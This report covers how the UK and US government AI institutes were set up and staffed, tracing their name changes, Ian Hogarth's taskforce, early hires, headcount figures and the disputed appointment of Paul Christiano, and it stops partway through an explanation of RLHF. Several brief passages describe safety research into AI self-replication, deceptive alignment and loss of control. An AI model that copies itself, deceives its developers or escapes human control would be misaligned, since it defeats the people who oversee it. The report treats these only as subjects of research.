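# Recruitment of AI safety researchers into the UK and US government AI institutes

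## What are the two institutes, and who counts as a safety researcher?

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence are small government bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The two governments had very few employees with first-hand knowledge of such models when they created the institutes in 2023. Some of the experts they then hired came from the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI.

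### Names, dates and parent departments

Both institutes have changed names more than once, and their abbreviations overlap. "AISI" has referred to the UK's AI Safety Institute, to the same body after it was renamed the AI Security Institute, and to the US AI Safety Institute. For simplicity, this report calls them the UK institute and the US institute, and gives the name used at the time only where it matters.

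The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 7 September 2023 it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its first progress report, published that day, described it as "a start-up inside government" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two months later, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that only the safety research and evaluations moved to the new institute. The department kept the taskforce's other work, which was to find new uses for AI in public services and build up the UK's own AI capabilities.

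The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presented the institute as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. A year later, the institute wrote that "there was no playbook" for what such a body should be. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2026 a new prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government. The same reorganisation created a new "AI Taskforce", separate from the 2023 taskforce, to drive the government's AI strategy. The government's website now lists the Cabinet Office as the institute's parent department, but the institute's own site still carries DSIT's name.

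The Biden administration announced the US institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, where it has remained. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, part of the institute's job was to support the department's duties under Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

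The third name followed an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order covers the federal government's official documents and communications. By 12 October the new name, usually shortened to CAISSI, had appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

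This last change barely affected the institute's written duties. Those listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) nearly word for word. The only differences are that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces two mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

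| Name | Dates | Parent department | Stated purpose | Stated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Foundation Model Taskforce, then Frontier AI Taskforce | 2023; second name from 7 September | DSIT | Build a research team that can evaluate risk from frontier AI | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| UK: AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to February 2025 | DSIT | Keep rapid, unexpected advances in AI from taking the UK and humanity by surprise | UK government |
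| UK: AI Security Institute | From 14 February 2025 | DSIT; Cabinet Office since July 2026 | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI; develop and test mitigations | AI Security Institute |
| US: AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 | Commerce (within NIST) | Mitigate the risks of AI and harness its benefits | NIST |
| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Commerce (within NIST) | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI | U.S. Department of Commerce |
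| US: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | From autumn 2026 | Commerce (within NIST) | As for CAISI, with "SI" for "AI" | NIST |

The UK wording still centres on risk, while the US wording has put industry first since 2025. At a March 2026 briefing, the first focus area CAISI staff listed was spreading AI through the American economy (NIST, 2026).

### Evaluations, and why they need consent

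An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In a simple test of hacking ability, for example, a tester gives a model a set of exercises on practice computers, counts how many it completes, and compares its score with those of other models.

The AI Security Institute has compared the cyber skills of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, with those of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister can use this gap to estimate how long the government has between a dangerous skill appearing in a closed model and anyone being able to download a model that has it.

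Other evaluations involve human subjects. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. The methods are still being developed, and on 24 November 2026 the US institute opened a three-month public comment period on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Testing a model after its release is fairly easy to arrange. The Chinese company Z.ai put GLM-5.2 online for download in June 2026, so the US institute could get the files without permission, and NIST lists the institute's assessment of the model. Testing a closed model already on sale is not much harder, since a government tester can use it as any customer would, but the developer may still refuse deeper access, such as access to a version without safeguards.

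Before a model's public release, the only copies are on the developer's computers, so evaluating it at that stage, known as pre-deployment testing, requires the developer's consent. Companies usually give government bodies access under voluntary agreements, without any legal duty to do so. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported in September 2023 that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised it "deep model access". In the US, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) covered agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release. Those agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives. The terms can therefore change with the government of the day, and a company that can refuse testing can presumably also negotiate how early the testers get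 access, how long they have and what they may publish.

Neither institute is a regulator. After the Bletchley summit, the UK AI Safety Institute gave itself three functions: evaluating advanced models before and after release, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. According to techUK (2024), a trade body for technology companies, developers still decide whether to release a model, and the institute does not label systems "safe" or "unsafe". It offers early warnings, keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and publishes only selected results. The US institute's duties cover voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations, and it has no power to compel a test, block a release or fine anyone. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press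 story, contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national safety standards.

techUK called the UK institute "an independent evaluator", and the ABC News story describes the US one as an independent division of the Commerce Department. Both are independent of AI companies but not of government. The companies do not run them, which was much of the original case for having them. The taskforce argued that without a neutral third party, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Even this independence is incomplete where a test needs the company's consent. Within government, the taskforce was functionally part of DSIT, its chair reported to both the prime minister and the department's secretary of state, and ministers answered to Parliament for it. The US institute sits two levels below a cabinet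 secretary.

### The AI safety community

The AI safety community differs from the many other people who study AI's effects in its main aim, which is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including humans losing control of it. In 1965, long before the technology existed, the mathematician I. J. Good, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker, argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, and that the outcome would then depend on whether it stayed docile. Good added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously," a line the UK government quoted when it introduced its institute.

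Much of the community's technical work falls under alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. Other safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study their inner workings, or design ways to contain a system that nobody can fully trust. In 2023 these researchers were concentrated in a few organisations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who had earlier led the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Its evaluation group, ARC Evals, had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves to new machines and keep running without human help. Redwood Research is another nonprofit laboratory, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI is an academic group at the University of California, Berkeley. The Center for AI Safety,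 in San Francisco, organised the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which hundreds of professors and several heads of AI companies signed. Most of the remaining researchers worked on safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

Many of these people have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources. Some of its funders and members treat preventing AI catastrophe as a priority. However, a person can work on alignment without any interest in the movement, and many effective altruists work on other problems, such as malaria or farm animal welfare.

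It is not always clear who belongs to the community. The taskforce's first advisory board had seven members, of whom one clearly belonged, or two on a broad definition. Christiano belongs on any definition. Yoshua Bengio is a harder case, because he won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and began warning publicly about catastrophic risk late in a long academic career. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, might worry just as much about an AI-assisted cyberattack, but she came to the subject through work on counter-terrorism and hostile states and shares none of the community's history. The other four were two national security officials, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, a co-founder of the company Entrepreneur First who was helping to prepare the summit.

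People from companies can be even harder to classify, because "safety" on a CV refers to several fields. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the taskforce's joint work with the security firm Trail of Bits, had run the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI. But Khlaaf specialised in verifying software for safety-critical systems, an engineering discipline that has its own methods and is much older than AI safety.

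Documented prior work is the most defensible basis for deciding who comes from the AI safety community. Someone counts if their research, past jobs or named projects show sustained work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Friendships do not count. Funding alone does not count either, because a grant is evidence of the funder's priorities, and researchers often take money from people they disagree with.

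This rule misclassifies some people. It excludes an official who privately shares all of the community's fears but has never published anything about them, and it includes an engineer who joined Redwood because the problems looked fun. It also leaves many hires unclassified, since the UK institute has tended to advertise where its staff used to work without saying what they did there. The Frontier AI Taskforce said its researchers had experience at Microsoft, DeepMind and three safety groups (the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety), but not how many had worked at each. The AI Security Institute mentions more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. An OpenAI alumnus may have worked on alignment, or on making the models run faster. The share of staff who came from the safety community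 can't be calculated from lists like these, and any precise figure for it is suspect unless it comes with names.

### Why governments had so few experts

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants. By Hogarth's count, only one was a frontier AI researcher: Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join that April. In May, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth quoted the remark and rejected the idea that this had to remain true, but it was nearly true of DSIT at the time.

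Part of the reason was money. Hogarth called these researchers "some of the hardest people to hire in the world", given the attention and funding then pouring into AI. There were also few places to learn the work. Frontier models came from a handful of companies with computing power that no ordinary government department had, so the people who understood them had mostly trained at those companies or at the few outside groups the companies let in. Even fewer people had experience testing for dangerous capabilities. A government that wanted to hire one in the summer of 2023 could look to the developers, whose work it was proposing to check, or to nonprofits such as ARC Evals, which came out of the AI safety community.

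## How did the UK bring safety researchers into government?

The UK government committed an initial £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, before the taskforce had a chair or a research team. Ministers wanted the money both to exploit advanced AI and to make it safer. Safety became more prominent after May, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunities to risks, and each of them agreed to let the taskforce test new models before release. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traced the institute's origin to this meeting, although the taskforce was already a month old. After the meeting, the taskforce could offer researchers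 the chance to test unreleased models, which no other government could.

### A chair from the technology industry

On 18 June the government announced that Ian Hogarth would chair the taskforce. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers said they had modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured the country's Covid-19 vaccines, and promised the new body the same "agility and delegated authority". Hogarth would report directly to Sunak and to the technology secretary.

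Even with this direct line, Hogarth had to follow the civil service's rules. DSIT's most senior official still answered for the taskforce's spending, and the Treasury's usual controls applied. Sunak did help him, though, most clearly by releasing Ollie Ilott from Downing Street to become the taskforce's director. Ilott had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Before that he had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, and teams that worked on the Brexit negotiations and legislation. He knew the civil service well, while Hogarth admitted in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report that he was "still learning how to speak 'civil service'".

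### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had invested in several companies whose products the taskforce was going to examine, including Anthropic. When the government announced his appointment, it said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote to DSIT in September to ask for more detail. Munby (2023), the department's permanent secretary, replied that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures for handling his investments, but that she would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive. Four months after Hogarth started, Munby was still "putting in place" the measures for his individual holdings.

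The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later disclosed the main terms in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). Four of Hogarth's investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three and arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI. He also sold a stake in Faculty, which the department had judged out of scope. Keeping it would have been awkward, because Faculty was one of the taskforce's partners by October 2023.

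The sale price was based on what the assets were worth in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened after he took the job. This cost him a great deal in Anthropic's case. The New York Times put the company's value at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion, a 225-fold rise before dilution. Hogarth told the newspaper that the choice had been "expensive" but right.

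He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a financial interest in, and not to share non-public information with outside interests. He kept his job at Plural, where he takes no part in investment decisions about companies within the institute's scope, although he can still hold a small passive share of a fund that owns such companies. These terms are fairly strict about money and stricter than Munby's letter suggested. But in the autumn of 2023, when the taskforce was choosing its partners and preparing for the summit, Parliament had to rely on the department's assurances about them.

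### The first recruits and the advisory board

Hogarth recruited publicly from the start. In a Twitter thread about his appointment, he invited any "AI specialist or safety researcher" to get in touch if they wanted to help. He wrote that he had £100 million to spend on AI safety, although the government had announced a broader use for the money. Someone with no connection to the taskforce copied the appeal to the Effective Altruism Forum, with a link to a sign-up form, under the title *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*. The poster noted that Hogarth had written a *Financial Times* article calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like" AI, and added that he "seems to take X-risks from AI seriously" (X-risks are existential risks, such as human extinction).

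The post is evidence that the news reached the safety community within days, but it doesn't show that many applicants came from there. Hogarth's account in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report is more useful. He wrote, without giving names, that on a recent trip to the San Francisco Bay Area he learned that AI researchers had been telling their networks to join, and that other people had been "spending their goodwill with company leaders" on the taskforce's behalf. Personal recommendations probably attracted many of the applicants that a job advert normally would, at least in the first few months.

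Hogarth and Nitarshan Rajkumar, DSIT's only frontier AI researcher, began hiring in July. By 7 September they had recruited two academics. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, where he headed the Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, agreed to help plan the research programme in the run-up to the Bletchley summit. Krueger clearly came from the AI safety community, since his group worked on deep learning and alignment. It is less clear whether Gal did, since Hogarth introduced him as a leader in machine learning generally. Krueger's role was temporary, and after about six months he returned to academia and AI safety advocacy.

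The advisory board, which Hogarth announced on the same day, included both AI researchers and national security officials because several of the risks involved national security. The researchers were Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The officials were Anne Keast-Butler of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security and a former venture capital investor. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, was there to speak about uses of AI in frontline services. Matt Clifford, the vice chair, was also the Prime Minister's representative for the summit.

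It is unclear how much advice the board gave. In May 2024 Hogarth thanked its members for their support but described no particular advice. The board probably helped recruitment mainly through its members' reputations. Christiano's presence would have stood out to researchers who doubted that a government department could do serious work on alignment, and the GCHQ director's to officials who thought the subject was science fiction. People also moved from this circle into the industry. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that Clifford later joined the company to lead its work with governments outside North America.

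### Borrowing people from outside organisations

When the first progress report came out, the summit was eight weeks away. The taskforce could not hire and train a full team in that time, so it borrowed staff from other organisations.

The taskforce brought in some people on secondment, meaning that they worked there temporarily without leaving their own organisations. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, co-founders of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects. Most of the other outsiders worked from their own organisations. ARC Evals helped assess risks "just beyond the frontier". Dan Hendrycks and his team at the Center for AI Safety helped the taskforce reach the wider scientific community. Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton contributed from the research organisation RAND.

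By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations. Four came from the AI safety community: Apollo Research, ARC Evals, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The others included RAND, Faculty, the security firm Trail of Bits and Gryphon Scientific. Apollo, one of the newest partners, looks for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. It worked with the taskforce on the possible loss of human control over AI. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted more than 20 partners by February.

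Hogarth called all of these arrangements partnerships and didn't specify which were paid contracts, or how large they were. The list doesn't distinguish a partner that ran a major set of tests from one that attended a few meetings, so it doesn't show who did most of the work.

The jobs that the institute went on to advertise are better evidence of the safety groups' influence. In January 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised for someone to lead its loss-of-control evaluations, with a focus on "autonomous replication and adaptation, and uncontrolled self-improvement". Hogarth had used the first half of that phrase four months earlier to describe the work of ARC Evals, a small nonprofit, with OpenAI and Anthropic.

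### What the taskforce could offer

Hogarth said the hardest part of building the taskforce was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. Pay in the field had risen sharply, and the leading AI organisations also offered prestige and a chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in October 2023. The mission was to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

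Someone who leaves an AI company for a government department normally loses access to the newest models and to most of the computing power needed to study them. A good cause would not have been enough if recruits could not do research, so Hogarth aimed to give them the same resources for safety work as they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI.

The companies had agreed in June to give the government "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled the technical details. According to TIME, the government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which would have let its researchers run and study the models on their own machines. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property and feared that other governments would demand the same. Officials soon realised that they could do their planned tests through a chat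 interface, and they dropped the request. TIME reported that they privately conceded it had been a mistake.

The tests still had to run on the developers' computers, and a company whose staff could watch them might adjust its model to pass. The government and the companies agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. They asked about harmless viruses instead, for example, on the theory that a model that can give detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus can do so for a dangerous one.

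Prospective recruits were therefore offered early access to models, but not the same access as a company's own researchers had. At the end of October 2023, Hogarth was still working with the companies to secure access. In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team but, according to Research Professional News, expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models. The institute had by then tested at least one model before release, so the committee was probably complaining that access was patchy. In January 2025, the institute still lacked the infrastructure, expertise and permission to examine the weights of frontier models.

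The government also took time to deliver the computing power it had promised, but it could do so without a company's agreement. At first the taskforce relied on help from 10 Downing Street's data science team. It also supported DSIT and the University of Bristol in launching Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised AI chips. Hogarth had described Isambard-AI to potential recruits in October 2023, before it existed. The AI Security Institute now advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources.

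### Recruits from OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford

The first senior recruit from a leading AI company was Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI in October 2023. Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. That job covered regulation, international agreements and safety protocols for future systems, and her Oxford doctoral thesis was also on AI governance. She specialised in how to control the development of AI more than in building or testing models, but by May 2024 she was the institute's chief technology officer. Perrigo (2024) reported in *Jade Leung* that she took a big pay cut. Leung later also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security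 Institute* (2026).

Hogarth announced Rumman Chowdhury's recruitment at the same time. Chowdhury had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team and had just helped run a very large red-teaming event, in which members of the public tried to make AI models misbehave. She worked on the social harm that AI systems cause and was the most prominent early recruit from that field. She stayed for about three months. Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that the institute and Chowdhury would find other ways to collaborate, partly so that she could continue her other projects.

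Chris Summerfield took charge of the institute's research on societal impacts and is still one of its research directors. He is a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford who had begun collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up.

Geoffrey Irving seems to have been the recruit Hogarth prized most. In July 2023 a candidate told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might hire some good people but would probably never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Seven months later Hogarth announced that Irving would be a research director. Irving had co-led a team at Google Brain that taught neural networks to prove theorems, then led OpenAI's Reflection Team, which worked on AGI safety, and then DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. His best-known idea is debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems more capable than their human overseers. Two systems argue about a question in front of a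 human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors.

Irving also wrote the fullest account of why a safety researcher would take such a job, *Why I joined AISI*, which gives two main reasons. He thought safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so it was urgent to show governments the risks and give them time to act. He also thought very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy, so one more would make a larger difference there than on a company's safety team. He asked many people for advice, and all but one agreed.

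Irving gave another reason for joining the government. He wrote that safety work inside an AI company also speeds up AI progress overall. He thought the benefits outweighed this risk in many cases, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". Only people who already believed that faster AI progress could be dangerous would feel this discomfort, and such people are common in the AI safety community. A government job relieved them of it, which a higher salary at a company could not do. This may explain some of the taskforce's success better than a general appeal to public service does, although one researcher's essay, which the institute published to attract applicants, is weak evidence of a whole team's motives.

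Irving did not include access to models or computing power among his reasons for joining. He asked what he would work on, since the institute already had people running evaluations, and someone replied, "What do you think?" Irving then wrote a long list on a whiteboard. After starting in April 2024, he spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. Irving and Gal have both since left.

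When Hogarth appealed for applicants in February 2024, he named Summerfield, Irving, Leung and Gal as people they could work with. Two had come from safety or governance teams at AI companies and two from Oxford. The pattern has shifted a little since then. The other current research director, Pawan Mudigonda, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind on the team behind AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to design better algorithms.

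### From personal contacts to open competition

By early 2024 the institute was advertising jobs on the civil service's normal website, but it had adapted the hiring process. Applicants for technical jobs now send a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments such as a coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. In interviews for non-technical jobs, the AI Security Institute doesn't require the rigid answer formats common in the civil service. It still takes people on secondment and on consulting contracts.

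The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. This matters because the field's specialists are concentrated in California. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. Security vetting limits foreign recruits more, though not every job needs it. The middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A newly arrived American can therefore test a model's safeguards but may have to wait years to see the intelligence needed to understand why a particular weakness matters.

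In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco to recruit in the Bay Area, work with the AI companies there and strengthen ties with the US government. National Technology News' *UK AI Safety Institute to open US office* reported that it would open that summer with a technical team under a research director. The institute's careers page now offers posts in London and in government offices in six other British towns and cities, but it doesn't mention San Francisco. London remains the main attraction, along with closeness to power. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), a job advert from August, promised "direct lines to No. 10".

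### How many researchers did the UK hire?

Hogarth wrote the four progress reports in the style of a start-up's updates to its investors. He chose to measure success by the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total was 3 years when he arrived in June 2023, more than 50 after 11 weeks and 150 by 30 October. In February 2024 he called this total the institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator, and reported 168 years.

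Adding up researchers' years of experience doesn't show how many researchers there are. Four professors with 15 years each have 60 years between them, as do 30 researchers with 2 years each, but the two teams could do very different amounts of work. The measure made some sense in the summer of 2023, because DSIT lacked expertise and ten new graduates would not have solved that. But in October Hogarth treated experience as if it were capacity. He reported that the taskforce had "tripled the capacity" of its research team, and the only figure he gave in support was the rise from 50 years of experience to 150.

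Around the same time, DSIT told Parliament that the taskforce had 14 researchers. Parallel Parliament's copy of the written answer is undated, but it uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, so it probably dates from between September and November 2023. Those 14 people averaged under four years of experience each if they were the team behind the September total, or almost 11 if they were the team behind the October total. After the starting point of one researcher with 3 years, Hogarth gave a headcount and total years of experience together only in February 2024, when he reported 23 technical researchers and 168 years, an average of a little over seven years each.

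Seven years goes back to early 2017, before OpenAI had built its first GPT model, so the total must include a good deal of general machine learning research. Hogarth never defined what counted. The total also grows without new hires, because 20 researchers who stay in their jobs add about five years every three months. That could account for more than a quarter of the 18 years the institute gained between November and January.

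| Date | Collective experience | Researchers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 7 September 2023 | More than 50 years | Not given | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Autumn 2023 | Not given | 14 | Parallel Parliament |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 years | Not given | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 5 February 2024 | 168 years | 23 | Hogarth |
| 20 May 2024 | Not given | More than 30 | Fourth progress report |
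| November 2026 | Not given | More than 100 "technical staff" | AI Security Institute |

The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) omitted the team's years of experience, and Hogarth wrote only that it had more than 30 technical researchers. The change made the figures easier to understand but harder to compare over time, because February 2024 is the only date after the starting point for which he gave both measures.

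In February 2024 Hogarth had also set a target of 50 to 60 people by the end of the year. He presumably meant technical researchers, since he gave the target in the same sentence as the figure of 23. Between February and May the team grew by roughly two researchers a month, a pace that would have brought it to about 45 by December. It may have hired faster in the second half of the year and reached 50. Whether it did is unknown, because there were no progress reports after the fourth and Ilott and Leung's November 2024 review, *Our First Year*, gave no headcount.

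There were always far fewer researchers than officials working on AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Bhatti, 2024), put the combined staff of the institute and DSIT's AI Policy Directorate at roughly 200 in February 2024, when the institute had 23 technical researchers. Comparisons between the institute and a company's safety team depend on which people each figure includes.

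The latest figures have the same problem. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff on its website, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams, while The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in total in May 2026. Either the newspaper counted mainly technical staff or the institute grew over the summer. By the institute's count, its technical team is about three times as large as in May 2024 and about 100 times as large as when Hogarth arrived.

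## How did the US institute hire, and why was Paul Christiano's appointment disputed?

The UK's taskforce was a new unit, but the US institute had to fit into NIST, which already had scientists, managers and ways of working. After announcing the institute in November 2023, the Biden administration took three months to name a director and five to name a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano. By then his name had leaked, and anonymous sources had told a reporter that NIST staff were threatening to resign over his appointment.

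### A new institute in an old agency

NIST specialises in measurement, and the technology news site VentureBeat noted that the agency counts "rigorous traceability" among its core skills. Traceability means that anyone can follow a measurement back, through a documented series of comparisons, to a recognised standard. A factory might check its thermometer against one at a laboratory, which might check its own against one at NIST. Nothing like this existed for measuring dangerous abilities in AI models. Two competent testers could give the same model different instructions and tools, get very different scores, and have no agreed way to settle whose were right.

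NIST had some experience with AI, having published a voluntary framework for managing its risks in January 2023. But Biden's executive order asked the agency to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and testing whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon is very different from giving advice on managing risk. Divyansh Kaushik, who worked on emerging technologies at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, told VentureBeat that NIST's research had always been methodical and "highly grounded", but that an evaluation programme for "hypothetical risks from general purpose models" was uncharted territory.

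The institute also had little money. In March 2024 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish it. The UK taskforce's initial £100 million was more than ten times as much, although it had to cover more than safety. NIST could lend offices, administrators and scientists to the new institute, but $10 million would not have paid for many researchers at the salaries AI companies offered, let alone for computing power.

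Federal rules also constrained hiring. For most civil service jobs, an agency has to advertise publicly, rate applicants against set criteria and wait for background checks, which usually takes months. Most of these jobs are also open only to US citizens, a tighter restriction than the UK institute faces for technical roles. Agencies can use faster routes for some posts. When the Commerce Department announced the institute's leaders, it didn't say which routes it had used.

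The executive order set tight deadlines, so the institute had a reason to avoid the slowest hiring procedures. Kaushik wrote on X that people should celebrate if NIST could hire someone quickly, because the order's "aggressive timelines" required it. NIST's scientists might reasonably have disagreed, since slow hiring gives an agency's existing staff time to learn who is coming and to object.

### The first leaders

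Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the institute's leaders in two rounds. In the first, in February 2024, she chose Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi, a longtime NIST engineer, as chief technology officer. Kelly was a former White House aide, according to *us ai safety institute director leaves* (2025). She left in February 2025, shortly after President Trump returned to office, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025).

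On 16 April 2024 NIST announced five more appointments, including Christiano's. Mara Quintero Campbell, the acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, was a lawyer who had managed internal operations for 300 staff at the Economic Development Administration, another part of the Commerce Department. Mark Latonero, the head of international engagement, had been deputy director of the White House office that coordinated federal AI policy. He had helped with Biden's executive order and, in an earlier job at NIST, with the risk framework.

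Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, had a doctorate in social anthropology and directed the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Before his university jobs, he spent more than a decade at DARPA and IARPA, which fund research for the US military and the intelligence agencies. His programmes there included work on measuring trust and trustworthiness. Rob Reich, a political scientist and philosopher, joined as a senior adviser while on public service leave from Stanford. According to NIST, his task was to make sure the institute heard from civil society organisations.

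Four of the seven leaders therefore came directly from federal government jobs or had recently worked in the White House, and Russell also had long government experience. Christiano is the only one whose documented prior work clearly places him in the AI safety community. Reich and Latonero had worked for years on the ethics and social effects of technology, which is a different field with different priorities. The leadership looked much like that of any new federal office in a fashionable area of policy, although someone who knew only the headlines about Christiano might have thought safety researchers were taking over the institute.

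Still, a simple count understates Christiano's importance. MeriTalk, a trade publication for government technology, called his role the most technical of the five new ones. He would design and conduct tests of frontier models, while the others would write strategy, run the office or deal with outside organisations. The institute existed largely to do such tests, so critics worried about the safety community's influence had good reason to look at his appointment first.

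### Christiano's record

Christiano has a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, and worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. His best-known work there was on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to METR's *Paul Christiano*, he led the research for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, an early paper on the method.

A programmer can write a rule that rewards a model for winning at chess, but nobody can write one that recognises a helpful answer. In RLHF, people instead look at pairs of the model's outputs and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to predict which outputs people will like, and the training process adjusts the first model to earn higher scores from the second.

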